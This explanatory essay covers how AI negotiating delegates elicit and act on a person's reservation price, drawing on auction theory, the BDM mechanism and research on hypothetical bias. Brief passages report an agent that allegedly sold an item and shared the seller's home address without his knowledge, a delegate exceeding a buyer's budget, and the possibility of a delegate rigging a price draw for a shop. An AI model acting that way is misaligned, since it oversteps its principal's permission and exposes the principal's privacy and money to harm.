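# How AI delegates learn what a person will pay or accept, and what misreporting does to the result

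## Reservation prices and the agent that acts on them

A reservation price is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Economists use the idea to analyse auctions and haggling, where each side knows its own limit and would like to know the other's. A person who has an estate agent or a piece of software bargain for them must somehow convey their limit, because without it the agent cannot tell which offers are acceptable.

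The *delegate* is an AI agent, usually a large language model that can browse, send messages and pay. It acts for a person or firm, the *principal*, and deals with a *counterparty*, which may be a human or a machine. In research papers, the delegate is also called a "proxy" or, if it bids in advertising auctions, an "autobidder".

Consumers can already use such delegates. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the September launch page for a personal agent that is free for most uses, says Muse can "negotiate on their behalf", such as by selling a car for more or lowering a bill. On 1 December, Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that AI traffic to US retail sites was up 91% from the year before, though that figure counts visits, not purchases by agents.

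### A bicycle worth $60 to one person and $40 to another

Suppose a used bicycle is worth $60 to a buyer and $40 to its owner. The buyer's *willingness to pay* (WTP) is $60, the most the buyer would pay for it. The owner's *willingness to accept* (WTA) is $40, the least the owner would take for it. People often ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

Any price between $40 and $60 leaves both the buyer and the seller better off. At $50 each gains $10; at $57 the buyer gains $3 and the seller $17. Economists call these gains *surplus*. If the buyer's limit is *v*, the seller's is *c* and the price is *p*, the buyer's surplus is *v − p*, the seller's is *p − c*, and the total is *v − c*, here $20. The price determines how the $20 is divided but doesn't change the total, which is lost only if they fail to agree.

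This gives each side a reason to keep its limit secret. An owner who knew the buyer would pay up to $60 could hold out for $59, and a buyer who knew the owner would accept as little as $40 could offer $41 and wait.

Theorists usually treat the $60 as a *private value*, meaning that it depends only on the buyer's own tastes and circumstances, and nothing the owner knows would change it. This is only roughly true of second-hand goods. If the owner knows of a hairline crack in the frame and the buyer doesn't, the buyer's $60 is based on a mistake, and the buyer would revise it on learning of the crack.

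A *dominant strategy* is a choice that does at least as well as any other, whatever the other side does. If the owner sets a fixed price of $52 for the bicycle, the buyer's dominant strategy is to act on their true limit, buying if the price is below $60 and leaving if it is above. Now suppose instead that each side reports a limit and they split the difference. Honest reports of $60 and $40 give a price of $50. If the buyer reports $50 instead, the price falls to $45. But if the owner also misreports and writes $52, the two reports no longer overlap and there is no deal. Reporting a price more favourable to oneself than the true one is called *shading*, and deciding how much to shade requires a guess about the other side.

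A procedure is *incentive-compatible* when honest reporting is each participant's best choice. In the strong version, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others report. A weaker version requires only that honesty be best when the others are honest too. Splitting the difference is not incentive-compatible in either sense, but economists have designed procedures that are.

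### How alternatives move the limit

The $60 is the most the buyer would pay if the alternative were having no bicycle, but few buyers face only that choice. If an equally good bicycle is for sale down the road at $55, the buyer should refuse to pay $58 for the first one. The buyer's WTP is still $60, but the reservation price in this deal has dropped to $55.

In general, a buyer's limit is their WTP minus what they would gain from the best alternative. With a WTP of $60, an equal bicycle at $55 offers a gain of $5, so the limit is $55. A slightly worse bicycle, worth $56 to the buyer and on sale at $50, offers a gain of $6 and lowers the limit to $54. Anything that makes the alternative harder to get raises the limit. If fetching the $55 bicycle costs $3 in bus fares, the gain falls to $2 and the limit rises to $58. If the bus is free but there is an even chance that someone else buys the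 bicycle first, the alternative is worth $2.50 on average, and a buyer who does not mind risk should go up to $57.50.

Sellers make the same calculation in reverse. A neighbour's firm offer of $48 raises the owner's floor from $40 to $48. Because the buyer can get the bicycle down the road for $55, the two parties now have $7 to bargain over instead of the original $20. Negotiation handbooks call a party's fallback its "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA.

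The principal therefore has to choose whether to give the delegate the underlying value or a limit already adjusted for alternatives. Suppose the buyer knows about the second bicycle and tells the delegate to go no higher than $55. An hour later the second bicycle sells. The delegate then turns down an offer of $57, a deal that would have left the buyer $3 ahead. If it had known the $60 value and the reason for the lower limit, it could have recalculated the limit. The delegate may also find out about alternatives before the principal does. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes agents that solicit and compare many quotes in parallel. With that much searching, a limit set in the morning can be out of date by noon. These are decent reasons to give a delegate the underlying value and let it make the adjustments. The risk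 is that the delegate then holds a more revealing number, which it could let slip.

### Numbers people give in its place

People seldom think in reservation prices, and shopping software seldom asks for one. Google's agentic checkout tracks an item and offers to buy it once the price has fallen far enough. *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025), Google's announcement of the feature, asks users for the "amount you want to spend" and promises an alert when the price is within their budget. Google's help page describes the same figure as "the price you set as your target", although a target is not the same as a budget and neither is a reservation price.

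A budget is the amount the principal can spend or has decided to spend. If a buyer has $100 but values the bicycle at $60, a delegate that treats $100 as the limit may pay $80 and leave the buyer $20 worse off. A budget can also be lower than the reservation price. If the buyer has only $45 until payday, they cannot pay $50, even though the bicycle is worth $60 to them.

A target is what the principal hopes to pay, say $45. An agent that treats it as a limit will miss deals. Google's checkout asks for confirmation before it buys, so the user can catch a limit that is too high, but not one that is too low. If the user enters $45 for something worth $60 to them and the price never drops below $52, they get no alert and miss, without finding out, a purchase that would have left them $8 better off.

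The opposite confusion, treating a hoped-for price as a limit, makes it hard to tell whether a delegate has failed. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI) about experiments with older models, describes a buyer who hoped to get a $1,000 iPhone for $500. The delegate agreed to pay $900, which the article counts as $400 over budget. If $500 was a firm limit, the delegate broke its instructions and the criticism is fair. If $500 was only a hope and the phone was worth $950 to the buyer, the delegate negotiated clumsily but still left the buyer $50 ahead.

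Sellers have the same trouble with the asking price. The bicycle's owner might ask $75 and expect to come down. A delegate that takes $75 for the floor will reject a $60 offer, and one that knows only that $75 is negotiable can't tell that $45 is acceptable and $35 is not. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, and complained that the agent "agreed a lowball price" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). "Lowball" could mean a price below Robb's floor, which is a loss, or one well under the asking price but still above his floor, which would leave him better off than not selling.

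A fair price, meaning what someone thinks a thing ought to cost, is harder to separate from a reservation price. It is often based on what others pay. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes a December 2025 test in which 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one shop in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Someone willing to pay $5 for eggs may object to $4.79 on learning that a neighbour paid $3.99. If they would now rather go without eggs than pay $4.79, resentment has lowered their reservation price. If they would complain but still buy, $3.99 is only their opinion of what eggs should cost, and a delegate that treats it as a limit will miss a purchase they would have made.

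### Three places where the price can go wrong

The reservation price passes from the principal to the delegate to the counterparty. The delegate may not get the right number from the principal, or may mishandle the number when dealing with the counterparty. The counterparty may also infer the number on its own, correctly or incorrectly.

Shahidi and colleagues describe the core problem in designing an agent as learning the principal's preferences and then making sure the agent honours them. They say the learning can fail because principals cannot state everything they want fully or consistently, or because agents misinterpret what principals do state. For example, a buyer who has never thought about the most they would pay may say "around fifty" while being ready to pay $60, and a delegate may then treat $50 as the ceiling.

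If a principal will pay at most $60, a delegate that works from $50 passes up every deal between $50 and $60 without the principal noticing. A delegate that works from $70 may buy at $66, which the principal will see on the bill. Complaints about delegates will therefore probably over-represent overpaying and include few missed deals.

Buyers have more to convey than sellers. Shahidi and colleagues contrast a home seller, who mainly trades price against speed, with a home buyer, who may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the schools. With so many dimensions, small errors in reporting can propagate. The bicycle's owner needs to tell a delegate little more than one number, but the buyer's $60 applies only to this bicycle. The same person might pay up to $35 for one with a rusted chain and $75 for one with new tyres and a rack, so a delegate that searches the listings needs a way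 to estimate what each bicycle is worth to the buyer.

A delegate can avoid part of this by asking. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, so the principal can judge each price as it comes up without ever naming a limit. The safeguard works only if the delegate asks. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports Robb's account that Muse made the keyboard deal and gave out his home address without his knowledge. According to Constantin, David Singleton of the Muse team replied that in similar cases the company had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked permission. Robb disputes that Muse did so in his case.

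A delegate that knows the correct reservation price still has to bargain. It will normally shade its offers, for example by opening at $42, and so will the other side's delegate. Some shading only changes where the price falls between $40 and $60, but if both delegates shade too much, the bicycle isn't sold.

The agent's skill also affects the result. In the experiments that Stanford HAI describes, buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2% more than buyers whose agent matched the seller's, and sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. The 2% understates the buyer's loss because it is a share of the price, not of the buyer's surplus. On a $50 bicycle, 2% is $1, but the buyer's surplus at that price is $10, so the buyer loses a tenth of it.

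**What the counterparty infers.** The counterparty will also try to estimate the principal's $60 reservation price. Some of the evidence comes from the delegate itself, for instance when it opens at $42 and jumps to $55 at the first refusal. *Preference leakage* is information about the principal's reservation price that reaches the counterparty without anyone choosing to disclose it. Other evidence doesn't come from the delegate. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) considers a seller's pricing agent that can combine a customer's data traces with population data, while the buyer's agent works from what its principal has told it, perhaps under a spending cap.

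A good estimate of what a buyer will pay is worth a lot to a seller. Xie cites Dubé and Misra's estimate that personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best uniform price and cut total consumer surplus by 23%. More than 60% of the consumers got a lower price, so the losses fell on a minority, presumably those who valued the product most.

A bad estimate can hurt both sides. Suppose both delegates are told to split the surplus evenly, and both know the owner's minimum is $40. The owner's delegate estimates the buyer's maximum at $84, so it asks for $62. The buyer's delegate knows the true maximum is $60, so it calculates an even split of $50 and cannot accept $62. The trade fails even though it would have produced $20 of surplus. Xie derives breakdowns of this sort and finds that verification can save the trade only when it covers the point in dispute. Here, proof that the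 owner's delegate followed the even-split rule would not help, because the delegates disagree about the buyer's maximum.

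## Mechanisms that reward an honest price

Splitting the difference gives each side a reason to misreport what it would pay or accept, because its report moves the price. Procedures that reward honesty use a person's report only to decide whether they trade, and take the price from something the person doesn't control, such as a rival's bid, a random draw or a printed list.

### The second-price auction

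Suppose the bicycle's owner invites sealed bids from three buyers, who value it at $60, $52 and $45. In an ordinary sealed-bid sale, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The $60 buyer gains nothing by winning at $60, so they bid less. How much less depends on what they expect the others to bid.

William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) works out the best bid for a simple case. If *N* bidders have values spread evenly over the same range, starting at zero, and all of them know this, each should bid (*N* − 1)/*N* of their value. With three bidders that is two-thirds, so the $60 buyer bids $40. A buyer who misjudges the number of rivals or what they can afford will bid the wrong amount.

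Vickrey proposed a different rule:

1. Each buyer submits a sealed bid.
2. The highest bidder gets the bicycle.
3. The winner pays the second-highest bid, and the others pay nothing.

If all three bid honestly, the $60 buyer wins, pays $52 and gains $8. No other bid would gain this buyer more, whatever the rivals bid. A winning buyer pays the highest rival bid, *m*, which they can't control. If *m* is below $60, an honest bid wins the bicycle for *m*, and any other bid either wins at the same price or loses. If *m* is above $60, an honest bid loses, and any bid high enough to win would mean paying more than the bicycle is worth to the buyer.

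Bidding $50 instead of the true $60 changes the result only if *m* lies between those two amounts. Here *m* is $52, so the buyer loses the auction and misses the $8 gain an honest bid would have brought. Bidding $70 changes the result only if *m* lies between $60 and $70. If the highest rival bid were $65, the buyer would win the bicycle at a loss of $5. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, and the buyer doesn't need to predict what others will bid. Vickrey counted this as a practical advantage, "a considerable saving in mental strain".

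The price has to be the second-highest bid. If the winner paid the third-highest bid instead, a buyer could gain by exaggerating. Suppose the buyer who values the item at $60 faced rival bids of $65 and $45. An honest bid of $60 would lose and earn nothing, but a bid of $70 would win at a price of $45, for a gain of $15.

The proof also depends on the seller following the rule. An owner who opens a $60 bid can invent another at $59, so that the winner pays $59 instead of $52. Vickrey proposed having a trustworthy third party hold and certify all the bids before the seller saw them, and showing the winner the runner-up's bid. He also had to assume that the bidders don't collude. If the $60 and $52 buyers agree that the $52 buyer will stay out, the price drops to $45.

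### A random price instead of a rival

Most of the time there is one buyer and nobody to bid against. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, or BDM, replaces the rival with a random number. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring utility by a single‐response sequential method*, wanted to measure the utility people attach to uncertain outcomes, but researchers now use the procedure for ordinary goods as well. For a buyer it works like this:

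1. The buyer states a price, *r*.
2. A random device picks a price, *p*.
3. If *p* is no higher than *r*, the buyer must take the bicycle and pay *p*. If *p* is higher, there is no sale.

A seller states the lowest price they would take, and sells at the random price if it is at least that high. The proof that honesty is the best strategy is the same as before, with *p* in place of *m*. A buyer who reports less than their true value can only lose purchases at prices below that value, and a buyer who reports more can only add purchases at prices above it.

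Suppose the bicycle is worth $60 to the buyer and the random price *p* is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. A buyer who reports *r* gains 60 − *p* dollars if the price is at most *r*, and nothing if it is higher. Averaged over all possible prices, the gain is (60*r* − *r*²/2)/100 dollars.

| Report | Expected gain | Loss compared with honesty |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $13.50 | $4.50 |
| $50 | $17.50 | $0.50 |
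| $55 | $17.88 | $0.12 |
| $60 | $18.00 | none |
| $80 | $16.00 | $2.00 |
| $100 | $10.00 | $8.00 |

The loss is (*r* − 60)²/200, which is tiny near the truth because it grows with the square of the error. An error of $5 costs about 12 cents and an error of $1 costs half a cent. BDM gives the buyer a reason to report $60, but hardly any reason to work out whether the right figure is $60 or $57, so a buyer who dislikes introspection could sensibly report a rough estimate such as $55.

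A designer can raise the penalty by concentrating the random prices near the likely answer. If they run only from $50 to $70, a report of $55 costs 62.5 cents, five times as much. But the designer then has to know roughly what the buyer will say before asking. Exaggerating beyond the range also adds no penalty, since reports of $70 and $700 lead to the same purchase at the same price.

With a *multiple price list*, the buyer gets a sheet of 20 prices, from $5 to $100 in steps of $5, and writes "buy" or "don't buy" beside each instead of naming a number. A random draw then selects one row, and the buyer has to do what they wrote there. Each answer matters only if its row is drawn, and then it works like a reply to a fixed price. A buyer who values the item at $60 should therefore write "buy" at every price below $60 and "don't buy" at every price above it.

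The list is easier to explain than BDM but gives a coarser answer. A buyer who says yes at $60 and no at $65 has a limit between the two. Refusing the $55 row by mistake means a one in 20 chance of missing out on $5, an expected loss of 25 cents, so the incentive to answer accurately is weak here too. Some people switch back and forth, accepting $40, refusing $45 and accepting $50, so their answers don't give a single price.

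### What the proof takes for granted

The case for trusting a BDM answer can be set out as an argument:

1. The report has no effect on the price.
2. If the good is itself a gamble, the principal's preferences obey expected-utility theory.
3. The range of prices that might come up does not change what the good is worth to the principal.
4. The principal understands the rules.
5. Therefore a principal who wants the best result will report their true limit.

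An experimenter can ensure that the answer doesn't affect the price by sealing the price in an envelope before asking the question. The other assumptions are about the person answering, and each has drawn serious criticism.

Expected-utility theory holds that people value a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A gamble's *certainty equivalent* is the sure sum that a person likes exactly as much as the gamble. Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, proved that the standard experimental design for finding this sum recovers it if and only if the person's preferences fit expected-utility theory.

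BDM can fail to reward an honest price when the item for sale is a gamble, because drawing the price at random adds a second gamble. Suppose Ann prefers $40 for certain to a 50% chance of $100, because she likes certainty. She may still prefer a 5% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $40. Expected-utility theory rules out this pair of preferences, since the second choice is the first with every probability cut to a tenth, but the pair isn't strange. Now suppose Ann owns the 50% ticket and has to state a selling price. She would sell at $40 only if $40 were drawn, so the sale no longer offers the certainty she values. Her best report may therefore be higher than the sum she would accept if someone simply offered her cash.

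This applies to more than lottery tickets, since a used bicycle with a one-in-ten chance of a cracked frame is also a gamble. Changing the random device won't reliably help, because Karni and Safra found the same weakness in a more general class of experiments. Their theorem doesn't give the size of the error, which may well be small for a bicycle that is almost certainly sound.

For a good with nothing uncertain about it, rewarding honesty requires only that someone who prefers the bicycle at $55 to no bicycle keeps that preference whatever other prices could have been drawn. Horowitz disputed even this assumption in a 2006 article, *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism is not necessarily incentive compatible*, whose subtitle extends the claim to goods that involve no chance. Disappointment, for example, can change the preference. A buyer who knows that most of the possible prices are under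 $20 may feel cheated by a draw of $55 and prefer to go without, but would feel lucky to draw $55 if the possible prices ran from $50 to $100.

Bohm reports in *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* that the upper bound of the random price tends to influence the selling prices people state. Experimenters who set that bound far above what any real buyer would pay may therefore have produced biased estimates. Bohm adds that experimenters often tell subjects that honesty is in their interest, which is evidently not enough to prevent this influence.

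*Flexible valuations for consumer goods as measured by the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism* finds a similar effect for buyers of consumer goods. The effect is largest when the random prices bunch just above or just below the person's average valuation. Concentrating prices near the expected answer to strengthen the incentives therefore also puts them where they distort the answer most.

According to *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* (Mamadehussene and Sguera, 2023), the usual explanation in the literature is that preferences depend on context, so the procedure briefly changes what people want and they faithfully report the changed preference. The alternative is that they are making a mistake.

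### The two-dollar card

Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tested for mistakes by using an object whose value they knew. They gave each subject a card they would redeem for $2 and used BDM to ask for the lowest price the subject would accept for it. The right answer is $2, because reporting $2 gives at least as much cash as any other report at every possible price, and more at some. A preference for certainty or a feeling about fair prices therefore can't justify a different answer. Only about one subject in six gave the right answer on the first try.

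Many of the subjects' errors were consistent with mistaking the task for a first-price sale, where a successful seller receives their own asking price. Suppose the random price runs from $0 to $6. Someone who believes they will receive their own ask should choose $4, midway between the card's $2 value and the top of the range. Under the real rules, that ask costs them 33 cents on average.

Cason and Plott conclude that researchers cannot assume such choices reveal people's preferences. A choice that seems to reflect an unusual preference may come from misunderstanding the task.

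The same misreading can produce the range effect that Bohm found. If the top price rises from $6 to $8, the confused seller's ask rises from $4 to $5, although the card is still worth $2. A researcher therefore can't tell from a shift in stated prices alone whether the good's value changed or the subject misunderstood. *Flexible valuations* considers misconceptions an unlikely cause of its results. But the price range also affects errors when the object has a fixed cash value, which context should not change. Mistakes probably explain a good part of the effect, with context-dependent preferences adding to it for real goods.

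It is less clear exactly what people misunderstand. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the card result, then ran four treatments to test whether confusion with a first-price auction could explain behaviour elsewhere. It could not explain both the BDM answers and the choices in closely related tasks. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* argues against extending the explanation from errors about a cash card to owners' habit of demanding more for a good than buyers offer. Neither objection makes untrained BDM answers reliable. Both concern the cause of the errors, which affects whether an analyst can correct them. If everyone made the same first-price mistake, the analyst could adjust the numbers afterwards, but a mixture of unknown mistakes provides no basis for an adjustment.

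### Training and simpler formats

One reply is that people can learn the rules. In *Testing willingness to pay elicitation mechanisms in the field*, Burchardi, de Quidt and colleagues (2021) tested several variants of BDM in rural Uganda, using a voucher with a known value as a check. They found that 86% of participants bid optimally for the voucher, compared with one in six in the other experiment, and that the variants differed little. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the Ugandan result suggests that BDM is not simply too difficult for ordinary people. Careful explanation probably accounts for much of the gap.

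The other approach is to make the right answer easier to see. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) starts from a puzzle about the *ascending clock auction*, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. In theory, choosing when to quit is the same decision as choosing a sealed second-price bid, but in laboratory experiments people do much better with the clock.

Li's explanation is based on how a person compares two plans. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at the point where it first differs from any alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. When the clock reaches $45, the $60 buyer gets nothing by quitting. If they stay in and plan to quit at $60, the worst they can get is also nothing. Once the price has passed $60, staying in can only bring a loss or nothing. The buyer therefore never has to think about what the others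 might be doing.

A sealed second-price auction fails this test. A bid of $70 might win the bicycle for $20, and an honest bid of $60 might win nothing, so the best result of exaggerating beats the worst result of honesty. The comparison is unfair, because the $60 bid would also have won against a rival bid of $20. But to see that, the buyer has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid in turn, and many people don't reason this way. BDM fails for the same reason, with the random price in place of the rival's bid.

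In Li's experiment, groups of four bid for money prizes that were worth a different known sum to each of them. Eighteen groups used sealed bids and 18 used the clock. Li measured the error in the final price as the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. Over the first five rounds, the error averaged $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 with the clock. Over the next five, it averaged $4.99 with sealed bids and $1.77 with the clock, though only the sealed bidders showed statistically significant evidence of learning. An honest winner could expect to earn only about $4 a round, which is less than the sealed bidders' average error even in the later rounds.

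The clock auction kept its advantage when Li added a random surcharge to make both auctions unfamiliar. A similar advantage appeared in a task without bidding, where people took turns receiving prizes. When they submitted ranked lists in advance, 36% of games ended differently than they would have under honest play, compared with 7% when each person picked from the prizes that were left.

It is less certain that obviousness in Li's sense is the reason. About half of the improvement appears when bidders submit sealed bids and then watch a clock play them out, without being able to act. Seeing live how many rivals remain accounts for most of the rest. The ability to decide as the price climbs, which Li's theory requires, adds little once bidders have had a few rounds of practice. This helps designers, because an animated display costs less than a live auction.

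BDM can also run on a clock. The displayed price climbs from zero until it reaches a hidden random price or the buyer quits. If it reaches the hidden price first, the buyer gets the bicycle at that price. For the $60 buyer, staying in up to $60 is now obviously dominant. But if the hidden price is $35, the sale happens at $35 and shows only that the buyer would pay at least that much. With hidden prices spread evenly from $0 to $100, the clock stops before $60 in 60% of cases. A buyer who understood the sealed version would have reported the full $60.

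The simplest format is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, such as "Will you buy this for $52?" Busara, a behavioural research organisation, lists it alongside BDM and price lists as a common method in development field experiments. The question is easy to answer, but someone who says yes could have a limit of $53 or $500. Researchers therefore have to offer different prices to many people and estimate the group's demand. That doesn't help a delegate, which needs to know one person's limit.

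### Binding questions from a delegate

A delegate can ask its principal to name a price in conversation, where the answer has no consequences, or it can make the answer binding, as in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) mechanism. For example, it could say, "Tell me your ceiling for this bicycle. I will then reveal a price that was fixed in advance, and I will buy if it is at or below your ceiling." This works only if the delegate can complete the purchase at whatever price is revealed.

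An experimenter can sell at a random price because the experimenter owns the goods and can afford to sell a $50 item for $12. A delegate usually owns nothing. Suppose a shop sells the bicycle for $50, and the company behind the delegate offers it at a random price from $0 to $100 and covers the difference when that price is below $50. The principal would otherwise pay up to $60, but they can always buy at the shop, so their reservation price in this deal, and their honest report, is $50. The company pays an average subsidy of $12.50 and learns only the shop price, not the $60.

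An easier source of prices is the market. The delegate first collects firm quotes that the principal hasn't seen, then asks for a ceiling, and buys at the lowest quote if the ceiling covers it. Suppose the principal would pay up to $60 and the lowest quote is $52. Reports of $53, $60 and $90 all lead to a purchase at $52, while a report of $50 loses an $8 gain. Honesty is best for the same reason as in BDM, and the delegate can complete any resulting deal because the quotes are firm. The delegate has no reason to pick a quote at random, since the principal would then sometimes pay $58 for something available at $52.

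The arrangement stops rewarding honesty if the ceiling affects the price in any way. This can easily happen, as it does with Google's price tracker. The shop sets the price, but the user's figure affects when they buy as well as whether they buy, and the price can change in the meantime. Suppose a user would pay up to $60 for the bicycle, which costs $59 today and has an even chance of dropping to $45 next week. If they enter $60, they get an offer now and gain $1 by taking it. If they enter $45, they have an even chance of gaining $15, worth $7.50 on average, so they do better to enter a target below their true limit.

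Haggling can also reward a principal for understating the most they will pay, because a delegate that knows it may go to $60 might settle for a higher price than one that thinks it must stop at $50. Even if today's purchase is at a fixed quote, a principal who expects the delegate to remember the answer and bargain with it tomorrow has some reason to understate it today. The delegate cannot solve this by drawing a random price for the trade, because an owner who privately will not accept less than $40 would refuse a draw of $35.

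The principal also has to trust the draw. If the principal says $60 and the delegate then announces a price of $59, the draw may have been unlucky, or the delegate may have rigged it for the shop. A third party can guard against this by recording the quotes before the principal answers, much like Vickrey's trusted holder. A clock reduces the need for trust because the principal sees every price before agreeing to it, and staying in up to $60 remains the best plan even if the hidden price is rigged. More generally, Li proves that obviously strategy-proof rules are exactly those that an organiser can support with promises each participant can check from their own dealings.

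To save effort, the delegate might ask about ten bicycles and make only one of the answers binding, but this also divides the incentive to answer each question accurately by ten. With random prices from $0 to $100, the penalty for a $5 error falls from 12 cents to little more than a cent, and the principal's patience then matters more than the money. For a single purchase with a firm quote, it is easier to show the principal the $52 price and ask for a yes or no. A binding question about the ceiling is worth the trouble mainly when the delegate will need the figure again, for instance because the $52 bicycle may sell before the payment goes through.

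## What people say they would pay and what they pay

Most delegates will ask the principal for a ceiling without committing them to pay it. The reply is a *stated preference*, an answer about a choice the person does not have to make. A *revealed preference* is one an observer infers from a choice the person made and had to pay for. A buyer who says "I'd go to $60 for that bicycle" states a preference, then reveals one by buying it for $52. A bid under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) mechanism also counts as a revealed preference, because the bidder may have to pay.

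*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when money is at stake. Researchers usually report it as a ratio. If buyers say they would pay $60 on average but pay $50, the ratio is 1.2 and the overstatement is 20%.

### From 21% to threefold

The figures closest to ordinary shopping come from *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020). It pooled 77 studies that each measured stated and real willingness to pay for the same product or service. Across 115 comparisons, people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average, though they understated it in 16 of the comparisons.

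Older estimates are much higher. In 2001 List and Gallet pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their values about threefold. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, used 28 studies that compared hypothetical and real payments using the same kind of question. The mean ratio of hypothetical to real values was 2.60, but the median was 1.35. The ten largest of the 83 ratios averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54.

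These ratios are so skewed that the choice of average matters a great deal. Suppose five studies find ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 10. The mean is 3.03 and the median is 1.35. Averaging the logarithms and converting back, as Schmidt and Bijmolt do, gives 1.93. They also dropped two extreme results first. Part of the gap between their 21% and the older "threefold" therefore comes from these choices rather than from differences in behaviour. In a larger collection of 462 observations from 87 studies, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) also found a mean well above the median, at 2.11 compared with 1.41.

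The type of good may matter too. Schmidt and Bijmolt covered only private goods, which people buy for their own use. The other collections also include public goods, such as a cleaner river, which many people enjoy at once. List and Gallet found less bias for private goods. Murphy and colleagues rechecked that result and it held, but in their own data it appeared only in some statistical models. Atozou and colleagues found nearly identical medians, 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones. The difference between means and medians probably explains more of the disagreement than the type of good does.

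### Asking directly or indirectly

Many marketing researchers distrust the direct question "What is the most you would pay?" They prefer *conjoint analysis*, in which people repeatedly choose among products that differ in price and other features, or choose none. The analyst estimates how much each feature adds to a product's appeal, then finds the highest price at which the person would still choose the product over nothing.

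Schmidt and Bijmolt found that such indirect methods are less accurate than asking people directly. For everyday goods, their model predicts that direct questions overstate what people will pay by 9% and indirect ones by 19%. For specialty goods, which take a lot of searching to find and compare, the overstatements are 28% and 40%. Someone who would actually pay $60 for a specialty item would say about $77 if asked directly, and a conjoint study would estimate about $84.

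Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose among options. This seems to conflict with Schmidt and Bijmolt, but Murphy's "choice" category also includes yes-or-no questions about a single price, which Schmidt and Bijmolt count as direct. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), a meta-analysis of 131 studies, does conflict with them, because it found that choice experiments, which are closely related to conjoint analysis, reduced the bias. For a delegate that needs one price for one product, the direct question takes less effort, and there is no good evidence that it is less accurate. Conjoint analysis may still be worth the extra effort if the delegate must value many versions of a product.

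All these figures depend on the "real" price being right, which Murphy and colleagues say they assume. Buyers who mistake BDM for a first-price sale should bid too little, which would exaggerate the gap between stated and real prices. Practice rounds should then narrow the gap, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the predicted overstatement from direct questions rises from 9% to 33% with practice. Only about a dozen comparisons involved practice, so their products may be unusual, but the result is a reason not to treat 9% or 21% as a precise correction.

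### Why the answers differ from the payments

One explanation is that people who won't have to pay have little reason to check their bank balance. A buyer with $45 until payday can say $60 as easily as $40. If so, the bias should grow with the price. Murphy and colleagues report that it grows steeply, with the ratio of stated to real amounts rising from about 1 when people say $10 to 2 when they say $32.50. This is partly because they sort by the stated amount, which is itself larger when people exaggerate. Schmidt and Bijmolt sort by the real amount, which skews the result in the opposite direction, and find that an extra $100 adds only about 2%. Failing to consider budgets probably explains some of the bias, but it's hard to say how much.

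People's answers may also reflect how they wish to see themselves. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), a university news article about Penn and Hu's work, opens with the guess that people like to see themselves as big spenders. The direction of this bias should depend on what flatters the speaker. A principal may name a generous price for ethically produced coffee, while one who is proud of finding bargains may say $45 for a bicycle and then happily pay $60. If self-image were the main cause, one might expect larger gaps for public goods, where paying looks virtuous, but the medians are nearly equal, which is mild evidence against this explanation.

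The third account treats the answer as a strategic choice. Carson, Groves and Machina set it out in a draft printed in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), which preceded a well-known 2007 article by Carson and Groves. They call a question *consequential* if the person thinks the answer might influence a decision and cares how that decision turns out. When a question is inconsequential, every answer leaves the person equally well off, so economic theory cannot predict which answer they will give or whether it will be honest.

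When a question is consequential, the answer that best serves the respondent depends on the decision it will inform. Suppose a firm asks whether people would buy a new product at $30. Anyone who might want it should say yes, because that makes the firm more likely to produce it, and they can decide later whether to buy. But if the firm is already going to produce it and the answers may affect its price, people should act as though $30 were too much.

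*Strategy and response to purchase intention questions* tested both predictions by asking 128 students the most they would pay for a bottle of speciality soda. The average answer was $1.27 when the price was already fixed at $1.50, and $1.14 when the answers would help set the price. When the answers would decide whether the soda went on sale, the average was $1.20, which is not significantly different from $1.27, and the theory predicted a higher figure. The $1.14 average fits the theory better, but the students in that group did not report feeling significantly more influence over the price.

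A second experiment, on a campus parking pass, changed both incentives at once. Students who thought their answers would decide whether a new garage was built scored 3.11 on a five-point scale of intention to buy, while those who thought their answers would set the price scored 2.53. This is better evidence that people answer strategically, though it doesn't show how much of the difference came from wanting a garage and how much from wanting a cheap pass.

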